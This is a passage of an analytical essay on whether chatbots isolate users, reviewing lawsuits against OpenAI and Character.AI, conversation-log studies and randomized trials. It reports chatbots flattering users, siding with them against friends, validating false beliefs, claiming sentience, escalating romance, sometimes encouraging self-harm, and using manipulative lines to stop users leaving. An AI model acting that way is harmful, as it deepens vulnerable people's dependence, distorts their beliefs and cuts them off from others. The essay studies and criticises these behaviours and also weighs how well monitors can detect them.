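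None of the categories the family lists covers isolation. The tool could flag a message because it mentioned suicide, but advice not to confide in one's mother might pass if it didn't mention suicide. The tool would have raised no alarm about Nadia, who never mentions harming herself. Even if every number in the complaint is right, the flags are evidence only that a machine could detect Adam's distress, not that it could detect what the chatbot was doing to his relationships.

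The family also points to a weakness in how OpenAI tested the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published scores for GPT-4o on tests with several rounds of conversation. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% over several rounds. On the day the family first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". This admission concerns refusing dangerous requests, but a model that follows a clear rule less reliably in long conversations seems unlikely to do better with a subtler problem such as isolation.

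### OpenAI's reply in Raine

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said in its court filing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Its lawyers also wrote that Adam had described several significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back years before he used ChatGPT. On the question of isolation, MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the company as stating that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted ones.

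Both sides' numbers can be correct. The family acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT often suggested getting help, but objects that it then continued the conversation. In one place, the lawyers replace a reply with a bracketed note that the chatbot at first resisted and gave crisis resources. Readers of the complaint therefore see the harmful replies in full but some of the protective ones only in summary.

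More than 100 referrals are good evidence that the system reacted to dangerous messages, but weak evidence that it detected a pattern, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline for the hundredth time in the same way as it did the first. Referring a user to strangers also doesn't cancel advice to keep things from a parent. Weighing the referrals against that advice would require knowing how they were spread over the seven months and what the chatbot wrote immediately after each one.

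The complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which gives OpenAI some support on causation. If he had also reached out to people he trusted without getting what he needed, part of his isolation had causes outside the conversation. But bad advice can still harm someone already at risk. As with Nadia, we couldn't tell even from the complete log how he would have fared otherwise.

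The complete log could at least show what each side left out. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the transcripts selectively and that the company had given them to the court under seal, so the public can't read them. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

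### Gordon, Soelberg and Habib

Austin Gordon, an adult, died in early November 2025, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI. According to CBS News, she alleges that he had already told ChatGPT he was sad and had discussed his mental health with it in detail. In a conversation that ended three days before police found him, the chatbot allegedly described the end of existence as peaceful and told him he need not be afraid. It also allegedly rewrote his favorite childhood book, *Goodnight Moon*, as what the suit calls a "suicide lullaby". Courthouse News reports that Gordon described having a religious experience during this conversation, and the chatbot praised him for it.

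The published allegations center on this one conversation, so they give less detail about how the relationship developed than the Raine complaint does, and they contain little about separation from other people. The alleged failure concerns context, because someone who asks about death out of curiosity may use the same words as someone who has spent weeks describing his despair. Whether the chatbot had that context depends on whether Gordon's earlier disclosures were still in the context window or stored by the memory feature. Gray's suit is now part of a group of cases in which other plaintiffs' lawyers allege that a persistent memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" to foster dependence. That claim is about ChatGPT's design, and Gordon's own records would be needed to show what the feature did in his case.

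OpenAI told CBS News that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments, working closely with mental health clinicians. The comment doesn't address the quoted messages. Gordon's last conversation took place about two months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that long interactions could weaken its safeguards, so the company knew of the general problem, though the model may not have had that information.

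The Soelberg case is closer to Nadia's, though its outcome was far worse. Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his family alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A separate suit by the executor of her estate alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The family accuses ChatGPT of confirming a false account of another person after hearing only from the man who believed it. ChatGPT couldn't check whether Adams was spying, but it didn't need to know that to avoid agreeing.

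A suit filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that conversations with ChatGPT made the boy believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A program can easily find such repetition, but one can't tell from the count alone who introduced the idea or who kept returning to it. A philosophy student's chats might contain just as many mentions. To attribute the pattern to the chatbot, one would have to read the messages in order and see whether the chatbot challenged the belief, left it alone or built on it.

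### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined 12 California suits against OpenAI into one proceeding (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). They include the Raine case, the Gordon case and the suit by the executor of Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the executor opposed it. The judge paused all 12 suits until a coordination judge took over. His order doesn't address whether any of the allegations are true.

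The legal organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on October 14, 2026, including the Habib case. Tech Justice Law expects them to join the earlier suits in the same proceeding. Its *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, about an earlier suit by Kristie Carrier, lists the absence of warnings about psychological dependence among OpenAI's alleged failings. Carrier also wants a court to order safeguards that are on by default. In April 2026, OpenAI failed to stop the suit by Soelberg's family. Plaintiffs also filed suits over Google's Gemini in November 2026.

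States have sued on different grounds. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and its Department of Legal Affairs alleges, among other things, that minors have become "addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion". On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in these suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and a second concerns the collection of children's data. The states use dependence as supporting evidence, arguing that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI is working to manipulate users and keep them engaged.

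A state can win a case about misleading safety claims without proving that a chatbot isolated any particular person. These suits may therefore reveal more about what OpenAI knew of its models' behavior than about any one relationship. Internal tests and complaints might show whether the company could already recognize sycophancy in logs when it released a model, which could help in judging whether a model can detect the problem itself.

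Character.AI's position is different because it may not survive. Kentucky has sued it too, and on October 12, 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), on November 4 the court approved rules for the sale.

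A closure would end many users' relationships with their characters at once, which is what distressed users of Soulmate. In a sale, the buyer could acquire users' private conversations. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data. Researchers could use the same conversation logs to check how often conversations like Sewell's occurred among users who never went to court.

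## What conversation logs from deployed chatbots show

Estimating how common harmful conversations are requires reading a large sample of ordinary ones. Chatbot companies hold those logs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published counts from theirs. Outside researchers have had to ask users for their logs. In most of these studies a language model did nearly all the reading, so each is also a rough test of whether a model outside the conversation can detect harm.

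### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered when that person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to any of these outcomes.

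First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three cover distortion of the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four cover attachment, dependency, vulnerability (such as an acute crisis) and authority projection, which means placing the AI's judgment above one's own. These four "amplifying factors" might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and a model summarized each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

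The table gives the three scales that bear most on relationships, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A pleasant routine of talking to the AI (1 in 150 conversations) | Preferring the AI to people for emotional needs (1 in 450 to 500) | No sense of self without the AI (1 in 1,200) |
| Dependency | Habitual checking, some discomfort without the AI (1 in 150) | Distress and trouble functioning when it is unavailable (1 in 450 to 500) | Inability to get through the day without it (1 in 2,500) |
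| Authority projection | Deferring to the AI on a particular subject (1 in 175) | Regularly ranking its judgment above one's own (1 in 8,500) | Submitting to it as a master, parent or god (1 in 3,900) |

The rate for severe authority projection, in the last row, is probably too high. Severe cases oddly outnumber moderate ones, and the group summaries suggest why. Some of the flagged conversations were role-play, and some merely contained computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". In the second most common relationship in the flagged conversations, the user insisted that Claude address them as master, which is the reverse of the relationship the category was meant to capture.

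To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these labels exactly and came within one level of 96%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers also ran the screening model on 5,000 other conversations, and it discarded about 12% of those that the full procedure rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The published rates are accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, but probably not from 1 in 1,300.

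Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs in these logs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In conversations about romance, Claude heard only the user's side but called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to block them.

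Nadia's conversation, however, would probably have received low scores for most of the month. Under the rating instructions, an AI does not distort a user's beliefs by validating their feelings, or their values by validating a negative opinion of a colleague that they have already expressed. Both rules are sensible, since people are entitled to their opinions, but they would exclude almost everything the chatbot told Nadia about Ruth. Its remark that Ruth couldn't see how much Nadia was dealing with might count as mild distortion, because it was a confident claim about someone else's mind. Only Nadia's last message, in which she found the chatbot easier to talk to than her friend, comes near the description of moderate attachment, and by then she had stopped answering Ruth.

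The attachment scale is also based only on what the user writes. A user whose affection Claude had encouraged would score the same as one whom Claude had repeatedly pointed toward other people. The study's rates for attachment and dependency therefore measure how often these patterns appear, but not who caused them.

### Higher risk with each amplifying factor

As each amplifying factor became more severe, a larger share of conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion. The rise was steadiest for dependency and vulnerability. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs became more frequent as each factor became more severe, most of all for authority projection and attachment.

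Part of this rise may come from the method, because the same model rated all seven scales from the same transcript and the definitions overlap. A user who asks Claude what to wear, what to eat and whether to go to work fits the descriptions of both severe dependency and severe distortion of actions, so those two scales are likely to rise together. Attachment overlaps less with the distortion scales, so its association with them is more informative, but that association doesn't establish that attachment made users easier to mislead.

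Anthropic interprets the results to mean that users mostly gave up their judgment voluntarily, by asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and that Claude complied. The company stands to benefit from that interpretation, but the summaries support it. Still, users' requests don't absolve the chatbot. Nadia also asked for sympathy every time, and a friend who kept giving it would bear some of the responsibility.

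In one group of conversations, users asked Claude the same anxious question again and again across 10 to 200 exchanges, often after promising to stop. Claude frequently told them that they were seeking reassurance or compared the pattern to obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they often agreed. So a model can sometimes recognize an unhealthy pattern during a conversation without an outside monitor, although repeated questions are among the easiest patterns to notice in a context window. But Claude described the pattern as something the user was doing and largely missed its own role, which was to keep the pattern going by giving reassurance with each new answer. The conversations continued.

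### Why approval can't serve as the alarm

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied the same seven scales to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

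Approval fell well below average when the transcript contained signs that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and then told it "it wasn't me". But when there were signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, their ratings were still above average, presumably because they still held the belief.

People who rate conversations are self-selected, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, so users may have liked something other than these replies. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. Still, one would expect lower ratings if users had found these replies unpleasant or suspicious, but the ratings were higher.

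Ratings also matter because companies train chatbots on them. A common method uses a preference model, a separate model that learns from people's choices to predict which of several replies they would prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If the preference model gave low scores to disempowering replies, training would tend to remove them.

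The researchers tested whether a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, would select against disempowering ones. They prepared 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply, for example by asking the model to settle a moral question for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the best reply from batches of increasing size. If it selected against disempowering replies, it would choose fewer of them as the batches grew and offered more alternatives. It chose them about as often from large batches as from small ones, so it neither favored nor reliably discouraged them. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes judging identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best", so the test could have missed a small effect.

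User approval therefore can't be relied on to reveal an unhealthy relationship. Nadia would have given a thumbs up to all four replies about Ruth, and a company that looked for trouble among badly rated conversations would have missed hers. Ratings reflect regret only after the damage is done, and only if the user returns to the same conversation to express it. A chatbot that judged its conduct by whether the user seemed pleased would miss the problem too.

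Anthropic acknowledges that its protections, like most safety tests, work mainly on single exchanges. The company also reports that disempowerment potential became more common during 2025 in conversations that users rated. It can't tell whether Claude changed, users became more open about their troubles, or different people began leaving ratings.

### Logs from people who suffered delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm involving a chatbot, many of them found through a support group called the Human Line Project. A random sample would contain few cases this extreme, and the researchers would know nothing about the people in it. In every log, the user showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had invented faster-than-light travel or that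 the chatbot was conscious. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

The logs contain 391,562 messages. The team defined 28 kinds of message, and a model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the definitions to each message, with the three before it as context. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. In 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 treated it as a person in some way.

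Several of these relationships grew out of ordinary tasks. One user asked for career advice, came to use the chatbot as the main place to think about life, and eventually planned a wedding with one of its characters. Another was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. A third showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' opinions that contradicted its claims to be conscious. The chatbot dismissed these outside views, which might have helped the user, and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

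Moore and colleagues then examined which messages went with longer conversations by predicting how many more messages would follow each one. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed sentience, apparently by more than half, and after it exaggerated its abilities or the importance of the user's ideas.

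The result shows mainly that romance and claims of sentience appear in long conversations, because the analysis compares messages at the same relative position. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation necessarily has more messages after it than one halfway through a 20-message conversation. Romance and claims of sentience may prolong a conversation, or a conversation may turn to them after several hundred messages, and the researchers leave both possibilities open.

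The order of messages helps a little more with attribution. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, which was false or at least unfounded. A chatbot looking for its own part in such a relationship could find these replies easily, because each one is a single message that it wrote.

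The logs also show that a chatbot can recognize distress without responding well to it. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings about 66% of the time, but it discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help only 56% of the time. In about 10% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

These figures come from 19 people, two of whom accounted for almost half the messages. The study has no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which messages are warning signs and which are simply common in long, friendly chats. The researchers say their definitions describe these logs and shouldn't be used to identify delusional ones.

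The median conversation in these logs was 14 messages long, which may be the most useful number for detection. Some conversations ran to thousands of messages, but many were short, even among people who came to serious harm. The heaviest user had 984 conversations over 583 days, and a monitor that checked one of those at random might well encounter a dozen unremarkable messages.

### OpenAI's counts

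In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment is close to emotional overreliance, but the announcement doesn't give the threshold for counting a user. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the result considerably. If the detector wrongly flagged even one user in a thousand, mistakes could account for most of the 0.15% of users counted.

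Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a more detailed study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. One group was heavy users, each of whom had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The other was a random sample of voice mode users.

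The study used 25 classifiers. Five checked the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If any of these flagged a conversation, more specific classifiers followed. Twelve of those covered the user's messages, for example whether the user sought support. Six covered ChatGPT's messages, for example whether it used a pet name or asked personal questions. The remaining two covered a user's message together with the reply. Classifying the two sides separately lets a company count what its model did apart from what the user did.

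Every classifier fired more often for heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A survey of the same two groups, with 4,076 responses, found smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in both groups saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed many of the people the researchers most wanted to hear from, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

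The researchers chose heavy users because they expected heavy and emotional use to go together. This is a poor way to find someone like Nadia, who might write a few messages a week. The study did follow about 6,000 heavy users for three months, which the Anthropic study could not do. However, the classifiers still labeled each conversation separately. A rising number of labels could show that a user was becoming more dependent, but not that a remark in March had contributed to a decision in April.

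### Chats that Character.AI users donated

Companion apps are harder to study from outside, and Character.AI has published nothing comparable about its own logs. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

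Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their most-used chatbot in their own words. Among those who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' model classified as companionship. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions and romantic role-play in 68%. If a chatbot asked these users whether they had come for company, even honest users would often give a misleading answer. The classification may overstate companionship, since a love scene in a story isn't necessarily a relationship.

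People who named companionship as their main use reported lower well-being than other users, by about half a point on the study's standardized scale. The gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. For users in general, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. Phang and colleagues found that very heavy use of ChatGPT was associated with signs of dependence. The two results seem to conflict, but both are compatible with the evidence from Suh and colleagues' survey that the purpose of use is more informative than the amount.

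People with fewer close contacts were also somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use. Zhang and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they, like Gallup's researchers, couldn't separate cause from effect.

### Why the rates differ so much

Severe attachment appears in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude, while emotional support appears in four out of five donated Character.AI sessions. The two figures are compatible because the studies counted different things among different people.

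| Study | Whose conversations | What the classifier read at once | A typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | A random sample of one week's consumer chats with Claude | One conversation | Severe attachment in 1 of 1,200 conversations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Not stated | Heightened attachment in 0.15% of users |
| Phang and colleagues | Heavy and randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode | One conversation, linked to others by the same user | More emotional cues among heavy users |
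| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who had suffered harm | One message and the three before it | Claims of sentience in 21% of chatbot messages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 237 Character.AI users who volunteered their chats | One session, in summary | Emotional support in 80% of sessions |

A rate can change severalfold depending on whether it counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations in a week, and one of those conversations shows strong attachment. The rate is 1% of users but only 0.1% of conversations, and lower still as a share of messages. OpenAI's two estimates differ in this way, by a factor of five.

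The products differ too. About 40% of the sampled Claude conversations involved software development, and people rarely form attachments while fixing code, whereas Character.AI's users come to talk to characters. The volunteers probably also differ from other users. Someone ashamed of a romance with a chatbot may refuse to donate the logs, and the people who gave theirs to Moore and colleagues had mostly realized that something was wrong. Nadia hasn't realized this about her own conversations, so she wouldn't have joined that study.

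Despite these differences, the studies agree that on general assistants, few conversations show strong attachment and a small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use. In the two studies that looked closely at what chatbots wrote, by Anthropic and by Moore and colleagues, the characteristic fault was that the chatbot endorsed or enlarged what the user proposed. This helps with self-detection because a model can check its own replies for this fault without knowing anything about the user's life.

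A chatbot can't reliably tell from its conversations alone whether a user is isolated. In the Character.AI study, people with fewer close contacts were more likely to tell the researchers that they used the app for companionship, but the share of companionship in the donated chats had no detectable relation to how many close contacts a donor had. With only 237 donors, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, the chats were a poor substitute for asking people about their friends, as the researchers did. If a user stopped mentioning her best friend, the log would look much the same whether she had lost the friend or had only stopped complaining about her.

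## What controlled trials show about the chatbot as a cause

Even a log that recorded the end of a friendship would not show whether the chatbot had contributed to it. Surveys such as Gallup's cannot establish the cause either, since loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The study therefore offers some support for each direction, but on different measures, and the researchers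 urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Someone who moves in with a partner may give up the chatbot, see more people and feel better. Enough such cases could produce the same link even if the chatbot harmed no one.

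### Two users with the same log

Suppose a second user, Clara, sends the same messages as Nadia, receives the same four replies, and also stops answering her friend. But Clara had decided to let the friendship fade before she opened the app, and if the chatbot had asked what her friend might have meant, she would have ignored the question. Nadia would have thought about it and gone to dinner. The replies caused Nadia to lose a friend but made no difference to what Clara did.

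No reader, however capable, could tell the two cases apart, because the transcripts are identical. The effect of the replies on each woman is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, but a transcript records only what happened.

A randomized trial supplies the missing comparison for groups of people. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users like Nadia to a chatbot that takes their side and another 1,000 to one that asks about the friend's side. If 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second stop answering a friend, the agreeable replies probably account for about 100 of the lost friendships, but the company couldn't tell which 100. If the agreeable replies never saved a friendship, the chance that they caused any particular one of the 300 losses would be about one in three.

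### Whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier

In the largest trial of this question, held in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the 12,365 participants were split evenly between the two groups. The people who chatted enjoyed their conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

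Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with an AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone a little less inclined to go out or call a friend. That is close to what happened to Nadia. But Fréget's suggestion is only a conjecture, because the trial varied whether people had personal conversations, not what the chatbot said in them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of removing access to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had them install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. About half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). Two weeks after access returned,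 the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact with people.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A good recipe from a chatbot may replace a call to the user's mother, but neither the model nor an outside monitor would find a fault in the reply. Self-detection that works by reviewing replies would therefore miss this route to isolation.

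Although participants were assigned at random, other features of the trial weaken the result. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for the full two weeks received an $80 bonus. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left. The researchers also found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

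Knowledge at Wharton describes other experiments in which one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and people who chatted daily for a week felt similar benefits. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students in which only those who texted a randomly chosen peer became less lonely. Texting a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

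*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the trial had 183 participants and that its control group played word games, which proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial doesn't rule out a small harm, because a simple two-group comparison with 183 people would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, four times the size of the one Zhao and colleagues first measured.

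These results may be compatible, because a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening and still add to it over a month if it replaces dinner with a friend. The French trial is the best evidence that personal use makes people lonelier on average, but neither it nor Zhao's trial can show which replies, if any, were responsible.

### Whether the chatbot's behavior matters

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

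Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although both the chatbot and the users behaved differently across the conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. But the trial didn't randomize how much people chatted, so, as in a survey, the loneliest may simply have chatted longest.

The chatbot may still have caused harm despite the lack of a significant effect. Every group used one, so if ChatGPT agreed too readily with users in every condition, comparing the conditions would not reveal the harm.

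In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, changed a chatbot's warmth by modifying its internal calculations. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that outsiders can modify in this way. They derived a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's calculations toward relationship-seeking behavior such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. By adding or subtracting the vector, they tested five doses, from -1 (coldest) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (warmest). A participant can't easily talk the model out of this change, as they might if it had only a written instruction to be warm.

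In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. The AI Security Institute's figures on how many people use AI for emotional purposes come from a survey of these participants before the trial. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

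The two warm versions made people feel more understood than the two cold ones did, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Sadness when conversations ended and the desire for future AI companionship were each 6 points higher. Attachment was strongest at a dose of about +0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about +0.3, close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

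Participants' enjoyment and attachment changed differently over the month. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations grew. For 23% of participants, this sadness increased while their liking for the chatbot declined, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that this pattern would appear in one additional person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and in one for every 11 when warm versions were combined with emotional topics.

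"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and someone who was merely sorry that the study was ending could fit the profile. The result doesn't show that participants' reliance had become compulsive or had damaged their other relationships.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health after the month, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. The second comparison isn't randomized, because the people who talked once were in a separate trial. Based on both comparisons, Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could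 have had from other conversations, without harming them directly. Access to earlier chats made little difference overall.

A chatbot that claims to have feelings and acts like a friend therefore has reason to suspect that it is adding to a user's attachment, even before the user shows any. It has much less reason to suspect that its warmth alone is separating the user from their friends.

Neither trial isolated the chatbot's main fault in Nadia's conversation, which was taking her side against Ruth. Zhao and colleagues cite a closer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding over time. If Nadia's chatbot had this effect, she might start to find Ruth tiring even if it never criticized Ruth.

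### Replies to a goodbye

The most specific evidence is about how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six apps reply to a goodbye, using 200 replies from each. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and judged whether the reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

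PolyBuzz responded to goodbyes with manipulation in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did. The conversations had lasted only four exchanges, so the apps can't have been reacting to a long relationship, and the behavior was probably built in or came from the characters' usual style. However, the researchers counted fairly mild lines as manipulation, including "You're leaving already?"

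They then tested such lines on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and sent a goodbye when the app told them to. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

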